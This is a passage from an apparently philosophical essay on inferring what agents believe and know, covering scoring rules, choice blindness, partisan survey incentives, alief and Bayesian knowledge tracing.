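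These constraints separate the two women with umbrellas. Suppose each woman hears and believes the forecast every morning, and neither's attitude to rain changes. On days when the forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, the woman with a ratio of 0.5 leaves her umbrella at home and the woman with a ratio of 0.1 takes hers. After a few weeks the neighbour roughly knows both ratios. When the woman with the ratio of 0.5 next sets out with an umbrella, he can conclude that she thinks rain more likely than not. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) separates the evidence in a similar way in a computer model, which infers an agent's desires from its other journeys, its beliefs from recent ones and where it is going from the current one. According to the paper, strongly irrational or adversarial routes would break the link between movement and intention.

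Different beliefs can lead to the same choices. A woman who always thinks rain twice as likely as the forecast says, and who has a ratio of 0.5, takes her umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 25 per cent. So does a woman who believes the forecast and has a ratio of 0.25. We can't tell them apart by watching when they take their umbrellas. We might be able to by watching when they hang out the washing, if we can assume that the first woman doubles the forecast for that decision too.

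Once we have ruled out absurd attributions, we still need to know when to attribute a belief, and which one. Bennett's answer develops the unity condition from his *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Suppose that an animal makes a certain noise whenever it sees a black patch in the middle of a clear sky. It may simply be wired to respond that way, or it may want its group to be safe, think it sees a predator, and call to warn the others. If only that sight brings on the noise, the wiring is enough to explain it. But suppose that dozens of different sights, sounds and smells bring on the same noise. We could posit a separate reflex for each, or look for a single stimulus we had missed, such as a faint smell, that was present every time. If there is none, and all the occasions have in common is that each gives the animal evidence of a predator nearby, then we cannot describe the pattern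 without the proposition *that there is a predator nearby*. According to Bennett, this entitles us to say that the animal believes it.

Each time the animal calls, it has evidence of a predator, though there may be no predator there. A predator that had no effect on the animal's mind could not explain the call. Because a harmless bird of the right shape could set off the call, the criterion allows for false beliefs. As a correction, Bennett adds that behaviour connects most directly with beliefs about means and ends, such as the belief that calling will keep the others safe, and that we can infer the belief about the predator only through those.

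Bennett's criterion is also relevant to the bad explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone who claims that the animal wants nothing and merely calls on certain occasions must still specify those occasions. If the shortest way to do so is "when it has evidence that there is a predator nearby", then they have used the proposition they meant to avoid, and on Bennett's view they have come close to attributing the belief. This gives us a reply to someone who doubts that the animal's behaviour has content, but not to someone who thinks that the animal wants its companions eaten and is very bad at arranging it.

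Many researchers rely on a different rule, which is never to explain behaviour by a "higher" mental state when a "lower" one would do. Suppose a chimpanzee called Sherman makes the sign for a rake to another chimpanzee, Austin. We could say that Sherman wants Austin to *think* that he wants the rake, but it is enough to say that he wants Austin to bring it. Bennett agrees about Sherman, but after accepting the rule for years, he decided that no deep truth lies behind it.

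The rule of preferring the lower explanation doesn't help when two explanations are equally high. When one is higher and they predict different behaviour, we should look for the behaviour that decides between them, which will often require an experiment. Until then we can follow the rule and expect the lower explanation to win, but this is reasonable only because most minds on this planet happen to be fairly simple. It could be unreasonable on other planets, and Bennett thinks it may already be unreasonable for young children and perhaps for chimpanzees.

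Two explanations of what an animal understands can predict exactly the same behaviour. Perhaps an animal has the concepts of one, two and three, but not four. Or perhaps it also has the concept of four, but something prevents it from using it except when it compares groups of four with other groups. We should normally prefer the first explanation, because the second adds a concept and an obstacle without predicting anything more. But the second would be better if our best theory of how the animal grasps one, two and three implied that it must also grasp four, and we had evidence of similar obstacles elsewhere. Ordinary standards of simplicity support both judgements, whereas a general preference for attributing less sophisticated minds would give the wrong answer in the latter case.

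The criterion becomes very demanding when the belief is about another mind. Suppose an animal's call makes its companions crawl under a bush. The caller may want them to believe that a predator is near, or it may just want them under the bush. If the call instead makes some run, others freeze and others climb, depending on their situation, it is simpler to suppose that the caller wants them to act suitably for a nearby predator than that it has a separate want for each response. But the caller may have learned only that its companions do not get eaten when it calls. To rule this out, the information would have to serve purposes with no common result. Bennett imagines an object that the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. We would have good reason to say that the caller wanted the others to believe something only if a call announcing such an object led to all these uses.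 Bennett admits that this may be more than any actual animal does, but he thinks it is too early to say, and he finds some observations of chimpanzees suggestive.

He leaves open why his procedure should work. The pattern in an animal's behaviour may be a reliable sign of an inner state, as a representationalist would say, or having the belief may simply be behaving in that way. To test his own opinion, he imagines discovering thousands of separate mechanisms in the animal's brain, each linking one stimulus to one response, with nothing that produces the overall pattern. He is sometimes strongly inclined to say that the animal would still have the belief, and at other times he is not so sure.

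## Inferring belief from what an agent says

A neighbour who sees a woman leave with an umbrella cannot tell what weather she expects until he knows how much she minds getting wet. He could ask her instead. If she says "yes, it's going to rain", her dislike of rain no longer seems to matter, since it gives her no reason to say so. But her answer shows that she believed it would rain only if four things are true:

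1. She understands the question as he does.
2. She has access to her belief, so that what she says depends on what she believes.
3. She is sincere.
4. She already held the opinion and did not form it because he asked.

We assume for now that the speaker and interpreter understand each other, since how an interpreter finds out what a speaker means is a large, separate problem. The other conditions can fail even between people who have spoken the same language all their lives.

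### Access to one's own beliefs

The woman may not have to examine her own mind to answer. Asked whether it will rain, she thinks about the clouds, and she will probably do the same if the neighbour asks whether she *believes* it will rain. Philosophers call belief *transparent* because we can often find out whether we believe something just by settling whether it is true. In *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief*, Peters (2018) suggests that we come to do this by learning that we can discover what other people believe about something by asking them whether it is so, and then putting the same question to ourselves.

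Peter Carruthers argued in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we always work out our own beliefs by interpretation, using the same faculty we use for other people's, but with more to go on, such as our feelings and inner speech. If he is right, asking people what they believe partly relies on their observations of themselves. Some evidence from childhood fits his theory. Peters cites an analysis of 178 studies, which found that young children are as bad at attributing false beliefs to themselves as to others.

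Carruthers also relies on experiments in which people misreport why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe several in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

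In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, they were more likely to say "Tide" than students who had not learned that pair. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had, but this was not evidence that the students knew what had influenced them. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for at least one, the number of people who reported an influence was more than twice the number the words could have influenced.

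Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked what influenced them, they answer from general ideas about what causes what. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same. If those who read it had been remembering what moved them, their answers should have been more accurate than the other students' guesses.

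Nisbett and Wilson admit that their experiments have weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. The experiments also don't rule out that people could sometimes report accurately, for instance if someone interrupted them during a decision and told them what to attend to.

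*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection. The position of the stockings was a cause of the decision but not part of the process of deciding, so a shopper could introspect perfectly well and still miss it. The objection is even stronger if we want to know what the shopper believes. A shopper who says the right-hand pair is the best may be wrong about the stockings and about how she reached her opinion, but she has given us no reason to doubt that she holds it.

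In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they took to be their own heartbeats. The sound sped up at slides that were followed by an electric shock and stayed steady at slides of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were irrelevant, but they did not say that they were less afraid. The usual interpretation is that they had concluded that snakes didn't frighten them much, but could not report this conclusion. But perhaps they never drew it, and the sounds made them bolder in some other way. The experiment found that what people said didn't match what they did, but we need a further argument to conclude that what they said was mistaken.

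### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. They showed each of 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

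Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of the 354 trials that had one, or 13 per cent. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. They explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as choices they had really made. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding.

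Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. The participants may still have known what they liked when they spoke. A participant who receives the photograph of the dark-haired woman may come to prefer that woman, so "I like her better" is true when the participant says it. She is then mistaken in thinking that she had this preference all along.

Another possibility is that participants noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people, who chose between photographs on a screen. After eight of their thirty choices, they were shown the picture they had rejected. They looked at each returned picture for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, but identified 84 per cent of them after the researchers revealed the trick. Their pupils widened more at swapped pictures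 than at the pictures they had chosen, even when they didn't object. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had gone along and given reasons for choosing them.

This is good evidence that some people who seem blind to their choices are being polite or obedient, but weaker evidence that the 2005 participants were. When *Restoring sight in choice blindness* repeated the test with black-and-white faces, the 23 participants objected to 60 per cent of the swaps but could later identify only 43 per cent, and about a quarter of the swaps went unreported both times. People in both experiments also objected immediately far more often than people in the card trick did, so the conditions were not very similar. And a person's pupils can widen at something unexpected without the person realising that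 anything is wrong.

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues changed how much participants trusted the experimenter. Halfway through the task, a fake error message stopped the computer, and an actor playing a researcher came to repair it. He acted confident with some participants and admitted to others that he lacked the skills. Of those who had met the incompetent researcher, 44 per cent reported the next swap, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of those who had seen no error. The effect had largely gone by the last swap. In two further experiments, people with a low opinion of the researchers also complained slightly more often about pictures that nobody had swapped, so they may simply have been more willing to speak up.

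How people are asked matters too. Marchant and colleagues cite earlier work in which detection of false feedback about people's choices rose from 33 to 80 per cent when an interviewer helped them recall how they had chosen. Politeness cannot fully explain why people accept false feedback, because *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports that people still claimed choices they had not made after researchers told them to watch for false ones.

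These experiments give us good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices, but much less reason to distrust their plain answers about the weather. Peters similarly argues against Carruthers that although people often interpret themselves, and often get it wrong, it doesn't follow that they have no other way of knowing what they believe.

### Sincerity, and what a dollar does to it

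Americans who support the president's party often say the economy is doing better than the party's opponents say it is. One explanation is that the two groups believe different things. Another is *cheerleading*, which *Partisan Bias in Surveys* describes as believing one answer but giving another to support one's party. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey that doesn't reward accuracy, because respondents lose nothing by giving an answer they don't believe.

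Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found in two experiments that paying people small sums for correct answers and for saying "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. According to a press article, *How is the economy doing*, $1 for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know" closed the gap completely on economic questions. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, used two nationally representative surveys and found that money and an on-screen appeal for accuracy each reduced the gap significantly. They conclude that many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless something prompts them to take it literally. If so, many of them are answering a different question, which is not exactly lying.

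A simple calculation shows why such small sums can have a large effect. Suppose a partisan is asked a question with four possible answers, and giving the one that flatters her party is worth 20 cents to her. Without payment, she gives that answer whatever she believes. Now suppose a correct answer earns $1. If she assigns another answer a probability of 0.9 and the flattering one 0.05, answering honestly is worth 90 cents to her and the flattering answer only 25, so she answers honestly. If the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25, answering honestly is worth 35 cents and the flattering answer 45, so she still gives the flattering one. The payment therefore works best on partisans who are confident that another answer is right.

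The 33 cents gives people who don't know the answer a reason to say so. Someone who thinks all four answers are equally likely can expect 25 cents from guessing, so she does better to admit ignorance unless she values cheering at more than 8 cents. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know. Later survey experiments suggest that the gap comes more from uninformed people guessing than from well-informed people cheering. Polls often encourage people to guess, and analysts then count wrong guesses as false beliefs.

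It is hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement is real belief. Some of the people who still disagree when paid may be like the one who goes on cheering for 45 cents. And even if payment closes the gap, that does not prove that everyone agreed all along. Payment may make people think harder and change their minds, although *How is the economy doing* reports John Bullock as saying that it makes answers more sincere but not necessarily more thoughtful. Payment may also lead someone who distrusts official statistics to give the official figure because she knows the researchers will mark her answer against it, which makes her answer accurate but less sincere than the one she would have given unpaid.

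### Paying for an honest probability

Paying a person for correct answers reveals which answer she thinks most likely, but not how strongly she believes it. Suppose the neighbour asks the woman to report her degree of belief in rain as a number r between 0 and 1. He might offer her r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it stays dry, but this rewards exaggeration. If her degree of belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars on average, while reporting 1 earns her 0.70 dollars.

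A *scoring rule*, which sets someone's payment by the probability she reports and what then happens, is *proper* if she expects to do best by reporting her real degree of belief. The best-known proper rule uses a quadratic penalty. She loses (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it does not, so a confident mistake costs her far more than a cautious one. If her real degree of belief is p, the penalty she expects is

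p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pr + r², which we can rewrite as

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), which depends only on what she believes. The other term is a square, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when r = p. She therefore expects the smallest penalty when she reports exactly what she believes. If she believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5 and 0.30 if she reports 1.

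Ramsey measured degrees of belief by offering gambles, and a scoring rule does the same, since each number the woman might report is a gamble on the weather. It therefore shares the problem of state-dependent utility, and it also assumes that she doesn't mind risk. Reporting 0.5 brings a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so a cautious person may report a number closer to 0.5 than her real degree of belief to avoid a larger penalty. The incentive to be exact is also weak. If the neighbour multiplies the penalty by $10, a report that differs from her real degree of belief by 0.1 costs her, on average, only 10 cents more than an honest one.

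Economists address the problem of risk with the *binarized scoring rule*. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the woman a fixed prize if her penalty is below that number, so a smaller penalty gives her a better chance of winning. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, her attitude to risk should not affect her answer, and she has the best chance of winning when she answers honestly.

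Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this remedy in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. The researchers gave participants the relevant probabilities and could therefore recognise a false report. Participants with information about the incentives misreported more than those without it, and the false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. When the researchers offered the same incentives as a plain choice between gambles, most people did not choose the gamble that was best according to the theory.

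One possible reason is that the rule makes a false report look attractive. Suppose someone believes an event has a probability of 0.2 and considers reporting 0.3. If the event happens, her penalty falls from 0.64 to 0.49. If it does not, her penalty rises only from 0.04 to 0.09. A possible reduction of 0.15 looks better than a possible increase of 0.05, and she has to weight both by their probabilities to see that reporting 0.3 raises her penalty on average. When people do not realise that a rule rewards honesty, it may be better to ask for an honest answer and say little about the formula.

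### Opinions formed on being asked

Scoring rules and ordinary surveys will both get a number from anyone, even someone who had never thought about the question. The procedure Peters describes helps explain why, since a person who asks herself whether something is so may make up her mind only then. Her answer is sincere and tells us what she now believes, but a belief she has just formed can't explain something she did earlier, such as taking her umbrella an hour ago.

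Treating an answer as a belief the person already held is often harmless. *Believe It or Not* (Thompson, 2016) gives the example that 1,567,885 is odd. We believed this before anyone asked, in the same sense that we believed there are fewer than nine planets. The problem arises when the person could easily have given the opposite answer.

Asking people whether they have always held a belief is not a reliable way to find out. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell, who measured people's attitudes and a week later had them write essays against their own views. Those who thought they had written freely tended to move towards the view in the essay. When asked to recall their attitudes from the week before, a comparison group did so accurately, but the people who had changed their minds said they had already held their new opinions.

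An observer therefore needs evidence from before the question, such as an earlier answer or something the person did. Failing that, he can make it easy for her to say she has no opinion. The 33-cent payment for "don't know" made this easier for the partisans, many of whom would otherwise have produced an answer.

### When sincere words and habits disagree

A person's behaviour may not match what she says even when all four conditions hold. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent. On the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her, and a clever remark from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white student. Does she believe that the races are equally intelligent?

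Schwitzgebel answers that she is an in-between case, like the man who keeps driving to his old office, and that once we have described all her dispositions there is nothing left to discover. This seems a fair description of her, but it does not explain why her reactions stopped matching her words, or how to make them match again.

Thompson distinguishes three explanations that try to go further. The simplest is that Juliet is irrational and believes both that the races are equal and that they are not. We would then expect her to reason from each belief, and to feel pressure to give one up when someone pointed out the conflict. Another is that her mind is divided into compartments, each with its own consistent set of beliefs. Her beliefs should then vary with the situation. She might judge job applications fairly in the morning, when she is using her arguments about equality, and misjudge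 the students in a classroom in the afternoon. Evidence that changed her mind in one setting might have no effect in the other.

The remaining explanation is that a second kind of mental state is involved besides belief, which the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls *alief*. As Thompson explains it, an alief is more primitive than a belief and is not conscious, but it combines with desires to produce behaviour much as a belief does. His example is a hiker who stands on a sturdy, transparent ledge over the Grand Canyon and trembles while sincerely denying that he is afraid. Gendler gives the same explanation of people who profess racial equality but connect black faces with negative characteristics in a test of their automatic associations. On her account, their aliefs conflict with their egalitarian beliefs. If this is right, argument should do little to change an alief, and practice or repeated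 exposure should do more. The hiker would be more likely to stop trembling after crossing the ledge every day for a month than after reading an engineer's report on it.

Juliet's state seems more like a belief than the hiker's trembling does. The hiker walked out onto the ledge and is not surprised when it holds, but Juliet is surprised when a black student does well, and surprise is normally a sign that someone expected something else. Her state may also lead her to conclusions, for instance about whom to recommend for a difficult job. Thompson is sceptical about alief for a related reason. He argues that we already distinguish deliberate judgements from unexamined beliefs, and that a conflict between them is not mysterious enough to require a new kind of state. He adds that we would soon have a great many such states if every puzzling piece of behaviour justified one.

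Perhaps Juliet accepts what she says without believing it. People sometimes *accept* a proposition, adopting it as a basis for reasoning or planning, when they don't believe it. A couple planning an outdoor wedding may think the chance of rain is only 30 per cent and still tell the caterer, "It's going to rain, so we need a tent." They have decided to plan as if it will rain because being caught without a tent would be much worse than having one they don't need. They aren't trying to deceive anyone. According to Thompson, most philosophers who draw this distinction treat belief as involuntary and responsive to evidence, and acceptance as a conscious act that may also respond to practical goals.

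In *Belief and Knowledge*, Carruthers thinks that something similar happens even when people have no practical goal. A juror weighs the evidence and decides that the defendant is guilty. Following the philosopher Keith Frankish, Carruthers argues that in many such cases she has formed an intention to think and act from then on as if he is guilty. If she later remembers deciding, she may also come to believe that she believes he is guilty, and act accordingly to be consistent. On this view, Juliet's studies may have left her with a commitment to equality. She would act on it when something reminded her of it, and otherwise act on her old expectations. A reminder just before she marks essays should then help, at least for a while.

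This may well be true of some people, but it is hard to believe of most jurors. A juror who has really decided that the defendant is guilty will usually be astonished if another man confesses, without having to remember her commitment. Making up her mind seems to have changed what she expects, which is a good reason to say that she has the belief as well as the intention.

Trusting actions over words does not work as a rule for all these cases, because actions also reflect wants, habits and fears. Driving to the old office out of habit is poor evidence that a man thinks he still works there. The partisans show that people sometimes say things they don't believe, yet the better evidence of their beliefs was also something they said, when they were paid to be accurate. A person's actions can also conflict with each other. The hiker's trembling suggests that he expects to fall, while his decision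 to walk out onto the ledge suggests that he does not.

How much weight each kind of evidence deserves depends partly on what we want to predict. If Juliet is about to vote on a university policy after a long debate, her arguments are probably the best guide to how she will vote. A black student deciding whether to ask her for a reference would learn more from her expression the last time he said something clever than from her arguments.

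## Telling what an agent knows

When Juliet marks an examination, she wants to find out what her students know, not just what they believe. If one student writes that Elizabeth I died in 1608, Juliet learns something about his beliefs. To credit a student who writes 1603 with knowing the date, Juliet must also judge that Elizabeth did die in 1603 and that the student did not get it right by luck.

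Because people can know only what is true, philosophers call knowledge *factive*. A person can therefore lose knowledge without changing at all, as Nagel points out in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution* (2017). A man who watches a ball go into a basket knows that it is there. If someone moves the ball after he leaves, he no longer knows this, though he has the same belief and will look in the same place. To tell whether he knows where the ball is, an observer would have to check the basket as well as study his behavior and brain.

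It is harder to check whether a belief is true only by luck. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues describe John, who believes he has a house key in his pocket. The key he put there fell straight out, but another key he had forgotten is in his jacket's other pocket. His belief is true, yet he does not seem to know that he has a key, and we can discover this only by finding out how he came to believe it.

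In one respect, knowledge is easier to attribute than belief. We can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper even if we don't know ourselves. We can't say that she "believes where" to buy one, so to attribute a belief to her we would have to name a shop.

### The examiner's calculation

In an examination, a lucky answer is a more common problem than a lucky belief. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a pupil knows a certain item. A pupil who knows it has a 0.1 chance of slipping and getting the question wrong. A pupil who does not know it has a 0.25 chance of guessing right, as on a question with four options. The chance that this pupil knows the item and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that she does not know it but guesses right is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If she answers correctly, the probability that she knows it is therefore

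0.36 / (0.36 + 0.15) ≈ 0.71.

A second correct answer raises this to about 0.90 if slips and guesses on the two questions are independent. If her first answer had been wrong, the probability would have fallen to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.45), or about 0.08.

If s is the chance of a slip and g is the chance of a lucky guess, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the pupil knows the item by (1 − s)/g, which is 3.6 here. A wrong answer multiplies the odds by s/(1 − g), which here means dividing them by 7.5.

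This calculation is the core of *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a model that Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994 to track students' knowledge as they learned to write short computer programs. Tutoring software still uses it, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026). The paper adds that neural networks can predict students' answers more accurately but lack an internal state that people can interpret.

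The full model includes a learning step, because a pupil who sees how she did on one question may know more by the next. If p is the probability that she knows the item after the teacher has taken her answer into account, and r is the chance that a pupil who does not know it learns it from one question, the new probability is

p + r(1 − p).

With r = 0.1, the first correct answer raises the teacher's estimate from 0.40 to 0.71, and the learning step raises it to 0.74. A second correct answer and another learning step raise it to 0.92. In the basic version pupils never forget, but later versions allow for forgetting.

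The learning step can make the estimate rise after a wrong answer. For a pupil who starts at 0.05, a wrong answer lowers the probability to less than 0.01, but the learning step then raises it to 0.11. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro want to exclude such cases. Their paper, *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, shows that the starting probability must then exceed (1 − g)r/(1 − s − g), or about 0.115 with these figures. But the rise seems reasonable if the pupil knew almost nothing and someone has just corrected her mistake.

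Nobody can see a guess or a slip, so the software has to estimate how common they are from past answers. This is impossible if it has only class averages. Beck and Chang noticed in 2007 that different combinations of prior knowledge and guessing predict exactly the same averages, and van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, explained why. If k is the share of pupils who know the item at the start, the proportion who answer correctly after j learning steps is

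1 − s − (1 − s − g)(1 − k)(1 − r)^j.

The guessing rate g and the share k who know the item at the start affect a class's average on each question only through the product (1 − s − g)(1 − k), where s is the slip rate. Suppose s is 10 per cent. If 40 per cent of a class know the item and the rest guess right 25 per cent of the time, the product is 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. If only 22 per cent know it but the rest guess right 40 per cent of the time, the product is 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39. Both classes average 51 per cent on the first question, and if they learn at the same rate, their averages will be identical on every later question.

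We can tell the classes apart from individual pupils' answers. If nobody learns anything between two questions, 36 per cent of the first class will get both right, but only 30 per cent of the second. Van de Sande concludes that the problem does not arise for sequences of individual answers that include both right and wrong ones, and Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, show that all the parameters can be recovered under mild conditions. Yet Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, still call it well known that different parameters may explain the same data equally well. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since with few pupils very different parameters may fit almost equally well, even if unlimited data would separate them.

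Doroudi and Brunskill distinguish this from the problem that the best-fitting parameters may make no sense. They may imply, for instance, that pupils who don't know an item are more likely to get it right than pupils who do. This can happen when pupils learn in a way that the model does not describe. We then have no reason to think that pupils in the state labelled "knows" know the item.

Even a model with sensible parameters can detect only lucky answers, not beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose a pupil copied the date of Elizabeth's death from a book that had it wrong, then misread her own notes, and the two errors cancelled out. She will write 1603 every time, and the model will assign a probability close to 1 that she knows the date. A teacher would do better by asking her how she found it out.

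### Competence and performance

Failing a test is weak evidence of ignorance only when people who know the answer often get it wrong. In the teacher's calculation, failure was strong evidence, and changed the odds more than success did. People who say that failure is weak evidence often appeal to a distinction from Noam Chomsky's linguistics between *competence*, what someone knows or is able to do, and *performance*, what they do on some occasion.

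Suppose the pupil has just moved to the country and the test is in English, so that even if she knows the item, she has a 0.6 chance of misunderstanding the question and getting it wrong. A wrong answer then lowers the probability that she knows the item only from 0.40 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.45), or about 0.35. More questions in English may not help much, because she is likely to get them wrong for the same reason, whereas the calculation for two answers assumed that slips were independent.

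The teacher can learn more by asking the question in the pupil's first language. If this brings the chance of a slip back down to 0.1, a correct answer raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.66, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.07. A good change to a test makes slips rarer without making guesses more successful. Replacing four options with "true or false" might also help a pupil with poor English, but it would raise the chance of a lucky guess to 0.5, so a correct answer would multiply the odds by at most 2.

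Changes to a lesson can affect performance and learning differently. Pradhan and colleagues describe a study of a reading tutor in which helping pupils increased how much they learned but also changed how often they guessed right, which affected their immediate answers. In another study, researchers varied the colour and spacing of arithmetic problems. Some arrangements improved pupils' immediate performance while others improved their long-term learning, so a teacher who went by the day's scores might have chosen the wrong arrangement.

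The distinction between having knowledge and showing it is easy to abuse, because one can always blame a failure on some obstacle. Bennett's imaginary animal, which supposedly has the concept of four but can hardly ever use it, illustrates the problem. Someone who says that an agent has hidden knowledge should be able to say what change to the test would reveal it. This applies both to a child who fails a false-belief task and to a language model that does not state something it may have stored.

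### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

So far we have assumed that people who know something also believe it. Colin Radford questioned this in "Knowledge: By Examples" (1966). In his story, a French Canadian called Jean is quizzed on English history, which he is sure he has never studied. He thinks he is only guessing, but he gets several answers right, including the date of Elizabeth's death. He once learned some of these dates but has forgotten doing so. Radford thinks Jean knows the date, because he learned it and still remembers it, but does not believe it, because he has no confidence in his answer.

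The examiner's calculation supports the view that Jean is not guessing. Suppose that before the quiz we thought there was a 0.05 chance that he had learned the date, and that his chance of answering correctly was 0.5 if he had learned it and 0.01 if he had not. His correct answer raises the probability that he learned it to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or about 0.72. A few more correct dates would leave little doubt that he had learned them, whatever he says about himself. Ramsey's method, however, would suggest that Jean has little confidence in his answer, because he would take a small sum for certain over a large prize that depended on the year being 1603.

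Ryle's account of the two verbs fits Jean well. He has the capacity to get the date right, but he has little tendency to act or speak as if Elizabeth died in 1603. He would not tell anyone this unless pressed, and he would not be surprised to hear it was 1605. For a representationalist, whether Jean believes it depends on how he uses the stored date. He can retrieve it under questioning, which is part of what a belief allows him to do, but he does not rely on it in his reasoning or planning.

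We can resist Radford's conclusion by denying that Jean knows the date. We normally expect people who know something to be able to tell it responsibly to someone who needs it, and Jean could not. Or we can say that Jean does have the belief but has lost access to it, so he is wrong about his own mind. This seems more plausible to me than denying that he knows, because it explains why he keeps getting the dates right.

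Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel tested what other people say about such cases in "Knowing That P without Believing That P" (2013). In one scenario, as Phillips and colleagues report it, Kate has studied hard for a history exam. The last question is when Queen Elizabeth died. Kate has gone over the date many times but is not confident she remembers it, so she decides to "just guess" and writes 1603. The vast majority of participants agreed that Kate knew the date, but only a small minority agreed that she believed it. Their answers to the other scenarios were similar.

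David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in the same year that Kate does have a belief, in the sense of a disposition she is not exercising while she hesitates. When they asked explicitly about belief in this sense, people's answers fitted the view that knowledge requires it. Wesley Buckwalter, Rose and John Turri later distinguished "thin" belief, which is little more than storing something as true, from "thick" belief, which also involves something like endorsing it. On their account, participants credit Kate with thin but not thick belief.

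These replies considerably weaken the case for knowledge without belief. In everyday English, "she doesn't believe it" often means that she isn't convinced, and Kate obviously isn't. But the replies also make the claim that knowledge requires belief less interesting, because the less it takes to count as believing something, the less we can predict from Kate's beliefs what she will say or do. An examiner who judges that Kate knows the date should not predict that she will bet on it.

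### Whether we notice knowledge before belief

Phillips and colleagues argue that the ability to tell what others know is more basic than the ability to tell what they believe, and does not depend on it. On their view, people do not attribute knowledge by first working out what someone believes and then checking that the belief is true and not a matter of luck. We might expect people to work in these stages if knowledge is belief that meets further conditions. But the claim is about how we understand one another, and it could be true even if everyone who knows something also believes it.

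How quickly people answer questions is one piece of evidence that they can judge what someone knows without first working out what he believes. In a 2018 study by Phillips and others, participants read about someone who had a true belief, no belief or an incompatible belief, then said as fast as they could whether he "knows" or "thinks" that something is so. They answered questions about knowledge faster, whether the right answer was yes or no. French speakers did too, although the French word for "think" is more common than the word for "know". If participants had needed to work out the belief first, they should have answered questions about belief faster. But asking whether someone "thinks" something can suggest that he is wrong, and participants may have needed time to set that suggestion aside.

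Other studies don't rely on those two words. Dungan and Saxe (2012) gave people a distracting task while asking them to predict where someone would look for an object. Participants made systematic errors when that person had a false belief about where the object was, but not when she knew. This result doesn't show whether belief in general is difficult to track or only *false* belief.

An experiment using a story about a boy called Maxi helps to separate knowledge from true belief. Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is away, his sister takes it out, eats some, thinks about putting it in the green cupboard, and then puts it back in the red one. Maxi's belief is still true, but only because she happened to put the chocolate back. Children of four to six, who can already tell what others know, failed to predict where he would look. When researchers changed such stories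 slightly so that the character really did know, children had no difficulty. Apes and monkeys show a similar pattern, according to Phillips and colleagues. This pattern seems to be their best evidence, because it suggests that even true belief is hard to track when it falls short of knowledge.

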